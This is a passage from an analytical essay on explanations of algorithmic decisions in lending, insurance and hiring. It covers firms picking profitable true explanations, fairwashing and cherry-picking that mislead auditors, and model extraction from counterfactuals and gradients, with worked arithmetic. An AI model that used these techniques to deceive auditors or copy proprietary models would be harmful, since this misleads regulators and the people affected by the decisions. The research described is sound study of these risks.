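Pamuk argues, less convincingly, that people who follow the advice come to fit the model's patterns, which makes the model more accurate and harder to reform. That happens only if changing the inputs also changes the risk they are meant to measure. If parents learn to arrive on time for appointments but nothing else improves, the model becomes less accurate. Barocas and colleagues note that if many borrowers act on explanations, the data may shift enough that the lender has to retrain its model.

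Explanations can also give decision makers power when they omit nothing that matters. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those the tool identified. Pamuk imagines a student who learns that she would have kept her visa if her posts had not contained certain phrases. The explanation would be accurate and easy to act on, and other foreign students would probably start censoring themselves.

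Pamuk's argument applies to private firms to the extent that people cannot go elsewhere, just as parents cannot choose another child protection agency. Borrowers can try another bank, but the next lender is likely to see the same poor SCHUFA score, so the argument applies more strongly to credit bureaus than to banks.

### Whether checkable explanations make decisions worse

A natural remedy for this dependence would be to require explanations that people can check. In the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz start from the interest in informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to understand and respond to decisions that affect her prospects. To serve this interest, an explanation has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended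 decisions, where the decision maker has to discover the criteria and cannot set them in advance.

For example, a firm hiring the head of a new research team may not know what it is looking for until it has met several candidates. If it owed each rejected candidate reasons that an outsider could check, it would tend to rely on things it can document, such as years of experience, and might hire a worse person. Cordasco and Véliz see the same problem in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot justify a general right to such full explanations, because a duty to give them would systematically make decisions worse. When people are owed a full explanation, it is on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

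Lending fits their condition only in part. A lender knows from the start that it wants repayment and only has to discover which facts predict it. The example lender could publish its five numbers without making worse decisions, unless applicants gamed them. A lender with a complex model might have to replace it with a simpler one to make its decisions checkable, and the simpler model would reject some applicants whom the complex one would have accepted. SCHUFA was evidently willing to accept any loss of accuracy from moving to twelve published criteria.

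*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) recommends against AI systems that take over the decision and leave people only to check the output. If people make the decision and use AI in other roles, they can explain the decision even when the AI is opaque. This would suit a hiring committee better than a lender that handles thousands of applications a day. The people deciding could still choose which of their reasons to mention.

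*No right to an explanation* goes further than Cordasco and Véliz by arguing that people usually have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Even if that is correct, it establishes only what firms and agencies owe people. A lender that explained nothing could not use explanations to steer its applicants, but they would know even less about how to qualify.

### What full disclosure would equalise

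Full disclosure would end the example lender's discretion over which explanations to give. With the three weights and two thresholds, the applicant could work out every true explanation herself. She would see that changing jobs lowers her score by ten points and that scoring ten points above the pass mark would halve her interest rate. She could also check the refusal by hand if the lender showed her the data it held on her.

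She would need the loan just as much. The lender would still choose the weights and could change them while she was working towards a target.

For a large model, Pamuk expects full transparency to empower mainly experts. Technical documentation gives an ordinary person more information than she can understand and too little explanation to interpret it correctly, so someone has to select, translate and simplify it. Government officials often do not understand the systems either, so they hire outside developers, often the firms that built the systems. These intermediaries have their own interests, and they gain influence over the officials and the public.

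Pamuk's main example is Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county has been unusually open, publishing much of its data, describing its method and commissioning outside evaluations. The system's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the model's predictions and said staff had reduced these disparities only because they mistrusted the model. Pamuk objects that this remained an academic dispute and never became a public reckoning with the families affected. That is a fair criticism, but without the county's openness the critics would have had much less information, and families might have heard only from the designers.

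Depending on experts is not always bad. Huang and Grote point out that ordinary people cannot test whether a model is reliable, but can reasonably expect experts to test it and report the result, much as they rely on scientists. This works if the experts are independent of the decision maker and can contradict each other. A loan applicant who can choose among several consumer advisers is still dependent, but less so than one who has only the lender's letter.

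Publishing a model also doesn't explain why the factors it uses should count. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people can plan and contest decisions better if an algorithm can help them understand why its decision is correct than if it is merely transparent. If the applicant had known that the lender wanted evidence of steady earnings, she might have reconsidered changing jobs, even without knowing any of the model's numbers.

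Pamuk wants officials to justify whole systems by defending their aims, the trade-offs they accepted and the effects on different groups. When the Covid-19 pandemic led the UK government to cancel school-leaving exams and assign grades by algorithm, almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. For those students, a counterfactual explanation would have amounted to advice to work harder. According to Pamuk, the government's account of its design choices set off protests and the resignation of the head of the exams regulator. The grades alone may have caused much of this reaction, since students received them at the same time and could compare them with their classmates'. Refused borrowers get their letters one at a time and rarely know anyone else the same lender has turned down.

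## Self-dealing: choosing the explanation that pays

The applicant who changed jobs relying on an accurate letter was harmed, though her lender did not intend it. In self-dealing, the decision maker uses its discretion over explanations to benefit itself at the subject's expense. The term is familiar from trust law, where a trustee is self-dealing if he sells himself the trust's house at a price he has set. Barocas and colleagues use it for the worst outcome of partial disclosure.

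An applicant may be unable to tell self-dealing from paternalism or carelessness, because all three can produce the same letter. Suppose three lenders each tell a refused applicant that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan, and none mentions that $10,000 more would have halved her interest rate. At the first, a manager thinks a $10,000 raise is beyond her and doesn't want to discourage her. This is paternalism, since he decides what is good for her without asking. At the second, the software reports the nearest change and nobody has thought about interest rates, which is carelessness. The third is self-dealing, because it has worked out what it would earn from each letter and sends the more profitable one.

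A falsified explanation is different because anyone with the model can refute it. Padding an explanation with unnecessary changes falls somewhere in between. If the lender told her that she needed $5,000 more income and $3,000 less debt, following the advice would raise her score to 93 and get her the loan, but she wouldn't have needed to pay off the debt.

A lender is not a trustee, but it owes a rejected applicant an explanation. Mentioning its most expensive loan first is therefore different from a shop putting its most expensive shoes in the window, which wrongs nobody. According to the legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote, Congress wanted the refusal notices required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to teach rejected applicants where their credit status falls short. An applicant who reads such a notice takes it as an account of her own case, and has less reason to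 be on her guard than she would with an advertisement.

### Two true letters about one loan

The applicant wants to borrow $10,000 for one year and repay it all at the end. The lender can truthfully send her either of these letters:

| The lender's letter | Score reached | Rate | Interest for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$5,000 more income would have got you a loan" | 90 | 18% | $1,800 |
| "$10,000 more income would have got you a loan at 9%" | 100 | 9% | $900 |

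The lender collects $900 more if she acts on the first letter. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who would accept only a low rate. If a lender tells her how to qualify for a high-interest loan, she learns nothing about how to get a cheaper one and may conclude that none is available. The lender's advertisements might correct that impression, but they would not give her the figure she needs to qualify.

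The second target may be easier to reach than it seems. Once the applicant earns $45,000, two more years in the same job add ten points and bring her to 100 without another raise. She might well wait if she could put off whatever she wants the money for, but the first letter gives her no reason to consider waiting.

The lender's additional $900 is not all profit, because people who score 90 presumably default more often than people who score 100. Suppose the lender pays 4% for the money it lends, and borrowers who default repay nothing. If 1% of borrowers at 9% default, the lender earns about $390 on an average loan. It earns the same at 18% if about 8.5% of borrowers default. The first letter is worth more to the lender only if fewer than that default. If more do, a lender that cares only about profit would use the second letter to send the applicant towards the cheaper loan. So an outsider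 would need to know the lender's losses, as well as the interest rates, to tell whether it has a motive to steer her towards the more expensive loan.

A lender acting in good faith would also send the profitable letter, because a program that looks for the smallest change stops at the first boundary, a score of 90, and never gets to the second. Wherever better scores earn lower rates, the convention of reporting the nearest change directs people to the most expensive loan they could qualify for.

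A lender can steer people in this way when it offers a counterfactual, whether voluntarily or to meet a legal duty to explain. US lenders that send only principal reasons cannot, because those reasons don't give applicants a target to meet.

### The argument and the motives behind it

Firms may be tempted to self-deal because a decision has several true explanations, and some are worth more to the firm than others. The firm chooses which one to send, and nobody outside can tell why it chose that one. A firm that wants to make money therefore has a reason to send the most profitable explanation, and little to fear if it does. Even if this argument is right, it shows only that firms are tempted, not how many give in.

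The example lender illustrates only one way to profit. Goethals and colleagues sort the motives into avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and increasing profit. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that she needed twice the income, even though she would also have been approved if she belonged to that group. The manufacturer of a self-driving car could choose to explain a crash by the other driver's actions. In their healthcare example, the bias depends on who gives the explanation, because a hospital gains from explanations that favour expensive treatment and an insurer from those that favour cheap treatment.

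Their least obvious scenario concerns applicants a firm does not want. The firm uses the same model for everybody but gives better advice to the people it prefers. It tells them that a slightly smaller loan would do, and tells the others that they need a far higher income or a different age. The example lender could do this to two applicants with identical records by telling one to earn $5,000 more and the other to clear her whole $10,000 debt. Both statements are true and both women got the same score, so an audit of the decisions alone would find nothing wrong.

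These scenarios are all hypothetical. Goethals and colleagues try to anticipate what could happen once such explanations become common, and they do not report that any hospital, bank or car maker has done any of this.

### Selling advertisements beside explanations

A firm may have no interest in what a rejected person does next. An employer, for example, usually doesn't care whether an applicant it turns down learns Python or goes to business school, but advertising would give it a reason to care.

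Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, propose an "explanation platform". If an employer's model rejects a candidate, the employer selects an explanation, for example that she would have got an interview if her CV had included Python, and sends it to the platform. Advertisers then bid for the space next to the explanation in an automatic auction that takes about a tenth of a second. If a company that sells Python courses wins, the candidate sees its advertisement under the explanation and the employer receives a share of the price. Greene and colleagues think people who have just learned what they lack are unusually good prospects for advertisers.

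They also see a public benefit. Few firms give consumers explanations of this kind, possibly because doing so brings in no money, and advertising could pay for them. But much of their paper examines how the scheme would go wrong. In their example, an employer could truthfully advise a candidate called Sally to learn Python, gain three more years of experience, or get an MBA from a top business school. Python would probably suit her best, but if business schools bid more than programming courses, the employer earns more by telling her to get an MBA.

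To estimate the sums involved, Greene and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and used DiCE to generate counterfactual explanations for 330 applicants. They scaled the results to the roughly 75.5 million credit card applications made in the United States each year, using typical prices and click rates for online advertisements. They assumed advertisers would pay ten times the usual price for explanations that mention property, housing, employment or a telephone.

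| What the lender does | Advertising revenue per year | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the program's normal settings | $4.5 million | 6 cents |
| Prefers explanations with expensive inputs | $9.4 million | 13 cents |
| Adds an expensive input to every explanation that lacks one | $11.2 million | 15 cents |
| Rejects more applicants | $14.7 million | 20 cents |
| Adds expensive inputs and rejects more applicants | $45.1 million | 60 cents |

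No sensible lender would pursue the tenfold increase in the last row. The assumed prices imply that this lender rejects about two-thirds of its applicants instead of one in eight. Each additional rejection brings in roughly 84 cents of advertising revenue, far less than a lender would expect to make from a creditworthy customer. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the lost lending income. Rejecting people to earn advertising revenue makes more sense for someone who has nothing to offer them, and they mention the possibility of advertising fake jobs to turn everyone down.

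The second row shows the more realistic danger, because choosing a different explanation costs the lender nothing and changes no decision. It doubles the revenue, although Greene and colleagues point out that this result depends on the assumed tenfold price. Even then it adds only about seven cents per applicant, which is tiny compared with the $900 at stake in the two letters about the loan. If the figures are even roughly right, a lender has much more reason to steer people towards its own products than towards an advertiser's. Employers and universities, which sell nothing to rejected applicants, are more likely to use the platform, though the amounts are small there too. Using the same method, Greene and colleagues estimate that Google would earn about $150,000 from explaining its decisions to all of its roughly three million yearly applicants.

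### Shared interests and standard software

Firms and the people they assess often want the same thing. A lender wants the applicant to be able to repay, and most advice that helps her qualify also makes her a better customer. An insurer that persuades a driver to buy a safer car has fewer claims to pay and can charge her less. If their interests always coincided, it would not matter that the firm chooses the explanation.

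The lender and the applicant both want her to earn more and get a loan, and their interests conflict only over the price. Both letters serve the shared interest, so a lender that sends the first can sincerely say that it is helping her. It gains by leaving out one sentence, about the 9% rate, which it could have printed at no extra cost. Self-dealing is probably more common in this form than as plainly bad advice, which tends to produce customers who cannot pay.

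Another reply is that firms buy software that produces reason codes, the standard phrases in refusal letters, so they don't choose explanations at all. The software treats everyone alike, and a lender that has never looked at the alternatives can't have picked the most profitable one.

A bad explanation doesn't necessarily show self-dealing, because an honest lender can misjudge which explanations people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked 20 online workers which explanations they preferred and compared their choices with the ones a distance measure would select. The two matched in only about 64% of cases, so an honest lender that relied on distance would have missed what people wanted about a third of the time. In a second study, 41 people spent two days on realistic credit applications, and a model of how they had weighed the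 options predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. Twenty workers are a very small sample, and people may prefer an explanation that isn't good for them. But the study suggests that some unhelpful letters are normal.

Software does not remove the choice, however. DiCE, for example, lets the user list the inputs that may appear in an explanation. Goethals and colleagues note that if a firm leaves sex and other sensitive attributes off the list, its explanations will never reveal discrimination. Greene and colleagues used a similar setting to favour the expensive inputs. A firm may have a good reason for such a setting, such as not wanting to advise people to change their sex. Intent is hard to establish even inside the firm, because the person who configured the program may not know what the lender earns at each interest rate, and the person who knows may never have seen the settings.

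Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own queries. This would take the choice away from the firm, but the example applicant could ask about a cheaper loan only if they knew it existed. Huang and Grote accept that people need some idea of what they are looking for, and suggest that someone such as a caseworker could help.

### Whether an outsider could tell

Research on deliberately misleading explanations first dealt with discrimination. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues described fairwashing, giving the false impression that a model is fair. One method used surrogate models, simple models that imitate a complicated one so that people can understand it. Many surrogates may imitate the original about equally well, and a firm can publish the one that looks fairest. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that discriminates against real people while the common explanation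 methods LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. These methods test a model on artificial records that often don't resemble anyone real, so its designer can make it act fairly on those records only.

Other researchers tried to detect fairwashing, for instance by checking whether a surrogate imitates the original less accurately for some groups than for others. Some difference is normal, since no surrogate is perfect, and no method eliminates the problem in general. Counterfactuals made deception simpler still, because a firm using them needs neither a rigged model nor a misleading surrogate. Goethals and colleagues cite tests on several datasets in which switching between counterfactual algorithms made it feasible to include or exclude a particular input.

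Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what an auditor could find out. They start from a complete procedure for producing explanations, made up of the model, the programs that generate candidate explanations, and a rule for ranking the candidates. A firm cherry-picks if it reports any candidate other than the one the rule ranks first. In their invented example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. His rule ranks explanations that change the fewest inputs first, so he should tell her that she would have been accepted if she were a man. Instead he tells her to earn up to €10,000 more and work two more years.

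Hinns and colleagues then simulated an audit using US census records. Bob generates ten explanations for each person by running DiCE from ten random starting points, and secretly avoids any that would change sex, relationship or marital status. If he claims to report the candidate closest to the person's actual record, an auditor with his model and code can rerun them and see that he often doesn't. If he claims to report the one with the fewest changes, many candidates tie, and he can break the ties in his own favour. In that case, the auditor finds nothing wrong for the first ten people, but when she checks a hundred, she finds eight whose explanations break the rule.

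This auditor has far more access than most, but without Bob's exact random settings she has to allow for chance. Hinns and colleagues ran both the honest and the restricted procedure many times on the same 500 people and compared 100 matched pairs of runs. In 25 of them, the restricted procedure changed fewer inputs on average, so the manipulated explanations looked better on the measure meant to expose them. Differences between versions of DiCE were larger than the differences within the version they had restricted. People who have only their letters would almost never be able to prove cherry-picking, even if they pooled them. Detection can be easier if the auditor knows that the model is simple, because a simple model cannot produce every combination of explanations. Hinns and colleagues mention that linear scorecards, like the example lender's, have long been standard in retail banking.

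Unlike Bob, who states a rule and then breaks it, the example lender can state that it reports the nearest change that reaches the lowest passing score, and follow that rule exactly. It is then blameless under the definition of cherry-picking, provided the rule is sound, but it still earns $900 more than it would by aiming at 100. An auditor would therefore have to ask why the lender adopted the rule and what it earns as a result, which explanation software cannot show. Regulators could demand this information, but a lender might refuse by calling its thresholds and margins confidential, whatever its actual reason for hiding them.

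Reputation might restrain a firm where audits don't. Greene and colleagues argue that a company wishing to stay in business has to consider how customers react to poor explanations, which limits how far it can pursue short-term revenue. This holds when advice fails noticeably, as it would if Sally finished her MBA and still got no interview. But an applicant who follows the first letter gets what the lender told her she would, and she may be grateful. The lender's reputation won't suffer unless she later meets someone with a similar record who pays 9%.

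Experiments give good evidence that a firm could choose explanations to suit itself and that an auditor would struggle to prove it. They don't show that firms actually do so, because the studies use invented characters and simulated revenues, and none documents a lender that compared two true explanations and sent the one that paid more. Even if no cases were known, that would not be very reassuring, because outsiders can see so little. The strongest evidence would come from inside a firm, such as an email about why it changed its settings, and a regulator or court could obtain it more easily than a researcher.

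### Explanations that cannot leave people worse off

If intentions are hard to prove, it may be more practical to restrict the explanations themselves. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS 2026) works out which kinds of explanation can never induce people to harm themselves. Strategic learning studies models whose subjects change their inputs in response to the model.

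Their main example is a car insurer. A customer has some recorded facts *ẍ*, such as her driving record and type of car, and the insurer's model *g* predicts the cost of her accidents, which determines her premium. She receives a quote and an explanation. She may then change something, for instance by installing a device that monitors her driving, and apply again with new facts *x*. Her utility, the value of the result to her, is

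*u*(*g*, *x*) = −*g*(*x*) − *c*(*ẍ*, *x*),

where *c* is what the change costs her in money, time and effort. She knows her own costs, and the insurer doesn't. A response is harmful if it leaves her with a lower utility than doing nothing.

With the whole model, she could work out her best response. Suppose instead that the insurer gives her a simplified model *f*, and she acts as if it were true. In one of Vo and colleagues' examples, the real model is *g*(*x*) = *x*² and her value is 5, so her predicted risk is 25. The insurer gives her the straight line that touches the curve at that point, *f*(*x*) = 10*x* − 25. On this line, each unit she gives up lowers her risk by 10. The first three units cost her 9 each and further units cost more, so she moves to 2. She expects her risk to fall by 30 at a cost of 27. It actually falls by only 21, from 25 to 4, so she ends up 6 worse off than if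 she had ignored the explanation, even though the line was accurate at her starting point.

Vo and colleagues derive a condition that a simplified model must meet to rule this out:

*f*(*ẍ*) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *g*(*ẍ*) − *g*(*x*) for every *x* that would really improve her prediction.

The simplified model must not predict a larger gain than the real one delivers. If it does so at any such point, then for some possible costs the customer would harm herself by trusting it. A simplified model that meets this condition could still mislead someone. LIME, SHAP and the approximation in the example do not guarantee that the condition holds. The applicant who changed jobs made the same kind of mistake as the insurance customer.

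Alternatively, the insurer can recommend an action and state its result, giving the customer a complete set of new values and the prediction she would then receive. She compares this with staying as she is, and makes the change only if it is worth it to her. The recommendation can't make her worse off if she either follows it exactly or does nothing, and the model stays the same. Counterfactual explanations are recommendations of this kind if they specify every input, including those that must stay as they are.

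Vo and colleagues also prove that a firm that wants to avoid harm can do as well with recommendations alone as with other explanations. If another explanation would lead a person to a harmless change, the firm can simply recommend that change. But people with identical records may differ in how hard they find the same change. Three such customers who receive the same simplified model could respond in three ways, while a single recommendation allows only two responses, following it or changing nothing. The result therefore covers a whole method of explaining only if people with the same record who get the same explanation respond in the same way. An insurer could come closer to meeting this condition by asking customers about themselves, for example whether they would prefer a driving course or a monitoring device.

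In the first experiment, 100 simulated people responded to explanations of a model with a curved graph. LIME led 95% of them to reduce their own utility, and the approximation method led 49% to. Recommendations harmed nobody, even when the researchers generated them at random. The experiment supports the proof but is a weak test of it, because the simulated people obeyed the proof's assumptions and simplified models do badly on that kind of curve.

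The other experiments come closer to self-dealing because they let the firm choose recommendations that serve its own goal, in this case accurate prediction after people had responded. On invented insurance data, an insurer that trained its model and its recommendations together had a test error of 0.0002, compared with 0.007 to 0.01 for insurers that followed a fixed rule for generating counterfactuals. On German credit data, training the two together scored 0.9 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the fixed rules. The simulated borrowers followed 84% of the recommendations from joint training and all of those from the fixed rules. A firm can thus gain from choosing its explanations deliberately without making anyone worse off than before, at least when its goal is accuracy and the people are simulated.

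But a profit-seeking firm can satisfy the same guarantee. Suppose that having the $10,000 for a year is worth $2,500 to the applicant, and that the effort of getting the raise, net of the higher pay, is equivalent to losing $400 for the smaller raise and $900 for the larger. She gains 2,500 − 1,800 − 400 = $300 if she acts on the letter about the 18% loan, and 2,500 − 900 − 900 = $700 if she acts on the letter about the 9% loan. Neither letter harms her in Vo and colleagues' sense, because both leave her better off than doing nothing, and she will accept whichever one she gets. The lender can send the letter about the 18% loan, collect the additional $900 and truthfully claim that its explanations never leave anyone worse off.

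A lender that knew her costs could go further and choose the most profitable recommendation she would still accept. The survey questions that help an insurer give suitable advice would also help it do this. Vo and colleagues' guarantee protects people from bad advice but was not meant to give them the best advice available, which would require comparing the explanation with the other true ones the firm could have sent.

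The applicant could make the comparison herself if the lender sent her both letters. Vo and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, their results also hold when a firm offers several recommendations and lets the person pick. The applicant would take the 9% loan, and the lender would forgo $900. The lender would also have disclosed a second point on its scale. Vo and colleagues mention that insurers may limit repeated enquiries to stop their models from leaking.

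## How much of a model explanations give away

If the lender sends the refused applicant both letters, she can aim for the cheaper loan, but she also learns two facts about a model the lender wants to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues don't estimate how many explanations it would take to reconstruct a model. Three are enough for the example lender's model, and the applicant can do the arithmetic by hand.

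Model extraction is computer scientists' term for rebuilding or closely copying a hidden model from its outputs or explanations. Each input the copier submits is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the copier can afford or the firm will allow. Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of test cases in which it gives the same result as the original. High fidelity can be misleading. If a lender approves 80% of its applicants, a worthless copy that approves everyone has a fidelity of 80%.

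### Three letters about one refusal

The refused applicant earns $40,000, has two years in her job and owes $10,000. Suppose the lender tells her about all three single changes that would have got her the loan: $5,000 more income, two more years in her job, or $10,000 less debt. She doesn't know that she was ten points short, but she knows that each change closes the same gap. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights of income, tenure and debt, then

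5 × *a* = 2 × *b* = −10 × *c*.

A year in the job therefore counts two and a half times as much as $1,000 of income, and $1,000 of debt counts half as much as $1,000 of income, in the opposite direction. If she sets the weight of debt at −1, the weight of income must be 2 and the weight of years in the job must be 5. She can then calculate the pass mark from any of the three changed records, for example 2 × 45 + 5 × 2 − 10 = 90.

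She now has the whole decision boundary. The lender may use weights of 20, 50 and −10 with a pass mark of 900, and she couldn't tell the difference, but every decision would be the same. If the lender adds that $10,000 more income would have earned her the 9% loan, she can calculate the second threshold as 2 × 50 + 5 × 2 − 10 = 100. She can then tell her neighbour whether the lender would accept him, and at what rate.

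She could also copy the model without any explanations, but more slowly. If the lender only answered yes or no to made-up applications, she could find the income at which the answer changes by halving the range each time. Finding it to within $100 in a range of $20,000 takes eight answers, while one counterfactual would be enough. She would then have to repeat the search for tenure and debt.

Restricting each person to one letter doesn't protect this lender either. With the spreads assumed earlier, a lender that adds up the scaled changes always writes about income. Suppose three refused applicants compare their letters:

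| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Income that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Second | $40,000 | 3 | $10,000 | $42,500 |
| Third | $40,000 | 2 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The first two letters show that a year in the job raises the score as much as $2,500 of income. The first and third show that $10,000 of debt lowers it as much as $5,000 of income raises it. The weights are again in the ratio 2 : 5 : −1. No letter mentions time in the job or debt, so the applicants can work this out only if they know that those are the other two inputs.

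Principal reasons give away much less. An applicant whose notice lists "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" learns two of the model's inputs but no point on its decision boundary. A US lender that sends only what Regulation B requires therefore reveals little about its model, even if applicants compare letters.

### How many counterfactuals a linear model can withstand

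The example lender's model is linear, so its boundary is flat. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves how many counterfactuals it takes to recover any such model. With *p* inputs, *p* independent points on the boundary determine it. A copier who can submit any record generally needs *p* + 1 counterfactuals, because the first is used to find the direction in which the software moves people. A linear scorecard with twelve inputs would therefore take thirteen. The three applicants above needed only three counterfactuals because their records happened to differ in useful ways.

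The number falls to one if the software measures distance in a straight line. The shortest way to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the suggested change shows how the surface is tilted. The straight-line letter described earlier suggested $4,090 more income, 0.102 more years in the job (about five weeks) and $1,310 less debt. An applicant who knows the spreads that the lender used ($10,000, one year and $8,000) can divide each change by the square of its spread:

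- income: 4.09 ÷ 100 = 0.0409
- tenure: 0.102 ÷ 1 = 0.102
- debt: −1.31 ÷ 64 = −0.0205

These are in the ratio 2 : 5 : −1, apart from rounding. The lender's choice of distance measure determines whether one letter reveals a single point or the whole model.

Otto and colleagues assume that inputs can take any value, that the copier knows the distance measure and that the software returns the exact nearest change. These assumptions would often fail for actual letters. For example, if the lender rounded to the nearest $1,000 and the nearest week, the same calculation would give weights of about 2.6, 6.2 and −1. Some inputs, such as whether a person has ever defaulted, can only be yes or no.

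A safety margin protects the lender's model less than rounding does. Some researchers recommend telling people to aim slightly past the boundary, so that they still pass if they fall a little short. Otto and colleagues find that this roughly doubles the number of queries needed to reconstruct the model when distance isn't measured in a straight line or a similarly smooth way. But if the example lender aimed at 92 points, it would tell the applicant to earn $6,000 more or stay 2.4 more years, and the ratio between the two weights would be unchanged. Her estimate of the pass mark would be off by two points, which she could correct with a few yes-or-no answers.

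Their results also cover logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. It turns a weighted sum into a probability, but the boundary between acceptance and refusal stays flat.

### When the boundary bends

If the example lender gave no credit for tenure beyond ten years, the refused applicant would still receive the same three letters and work out the same formula. The formula would be correct for applicants with up to ten years in their jobs, but it would overrate those with more. A man who earns $15,000, has been in his job for fifteen years and owes $5,000 would get 30 + 75 − 5 = 100 points and a cheap loan under her formula, while the lender would give him 30 + 50 − 5 = 75 and refuse him. She could discover the cap only from a letter to someone with more than ten years' tenure.

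A model with many inputs can have a decision boundary that bends where few applicants fall, and the effect of one input may depend on several others. Each counterfactual then shows the boundary only near one person, so someone copying the model has to collect points from many different people or accept a copy that is right most of the time.

### Copying with and without explanations

The first well-known attacks on commercial services used no explanations. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied online services where customers could train a model and, on some of them, charge others for its predictions. They trained the target models in their own accounts, so they attacked no real customer. The services returned a precise probability with each prediction. For a logistic regression with *d* inputs, each probability gives one equation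 in the *d* + 1 unknown parameters, so *d* + 1 queries are enough. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and cost under ten cents on Google's platform.

A model on Amazon's service that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes to copy. On BigML, another service, a decision tree trained on German credit data took 1,150 queries and under eleven minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. For several kinds of model, copies made from only the decisions, without the probabilities, still agreed with the originals more than 99% of the time, but they took up to 100 times as many queries to make.

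Explanations can reduce that number sharply. A gradient explanation lists how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. For the example lender, the list would be 2, 5 and −1 for every applicant, and these are the model's weights. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out that one gradient reveals the weights of any linear model. They also trained networks to classify images and then trained copies of them, with and without gradients. For a small network that read handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, which produces clearer pictures for people to look at, gave practically no protection against copying.

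A gradient reveals so much because it contains one number for every input, which means 784 numbers for a picture of a digit. Lenders don't normally send applicants anything like that. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) studied explanations closer to those in a refusal letter. They trained neural networks on three public datasets and used DiCE to return a counterfactual with each decision. The copier submitted records from the same population and trained a copy on the decisions and counterfactuals.

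| Data | What the model predicts | Fidelity, 250 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Fidelity of a copy made from decisions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Income above $50,000 | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Florida offenders | New offence within two years | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Taiwanese credit cards | Default | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The copier gained little from knowing how the original network was built and more from knowing the population. On the census data, a copier who knew only how each input was distributed separately still reached about 93% with 1,000 queries. One who knew nothing and submitted random records reached about 85%.

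These comparisons probably exaggerate what the counterfactuals contributed. On the Florida data, the copy made from decisions alone had a fidelity of 71% when it used the same network design as the original, and 85% when the copier tried several designs. A stronger attempt without explanations might have narrowed the gap further. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, argue that researchers should test the same copier with the same query budget, with and without the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the difference. Many studies also change the copier's method when they add explanations.

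Counterfactuals also have a weakness as training material, because the suggested record usually lies just past the boundary while the applicant's own record may be far behind it. A copy can separate the two correctly with its boundary anywhere between them. *DualCF* (2022) addresses this by also requesting a counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lies just back on the refusal side. Each pair of counterfactuals then closely encloses the boundary, so the copier needs far fewer queries to make a faithful copy.

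### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions such as "Is income above $45,000?" *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to rebuild one perfectly, along with models that combine many trees. The copier starts with a box that contains every possible record and asks for the counterfactual nearest to the record at its centre. Each boundary in a tree runs along a fixed value of one input, so the counterfactual reveals one of those values, and the copier splits the box there. In the paper's example, two inputs run from 0 to 1 and the counterfactual for (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a boundary at 0.4 on the second input. The copier repeats this in each part until the software finds no counterfactual inside it, which means everyone in that part gets the same decision.

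The finished copy agrees with the original on all possible records, not just on a test sample. According to Oksuz and colleagues, making it took orders of magnitude fewer queries in many settings than Tramèr and colleagues' method for trees.

In the worst case, though, the number of queries grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Each box takes one query, whether the copier cuts it or finishes with it. With two inputs and three cut values on each, there are at most 16 finished boxes, which take 31 queries. With ten such inputs, there can be 1,048,576 finished boxes, which take about 2.1 million. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method of cutting up boxes has a better worst-case ratio of queries used to the fewest possible. Most real trees are simpler. But the method also requires software that will search for a counterfactual inside a box the copier chooses, which a refusal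 letter doesn't provide.

Some firms explain a decision by stating a rule. If a lender writes that it refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, it reveals the outcome for that whole group, and anyone copying the model can add the rule to the copy. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) tested copiers with 2,000 queries each on three credit datasets. They propose true explanations that hide most of the decision boundary, but concede that nothing fully protects a model from a large number of queries, even if the firm explains nothing.

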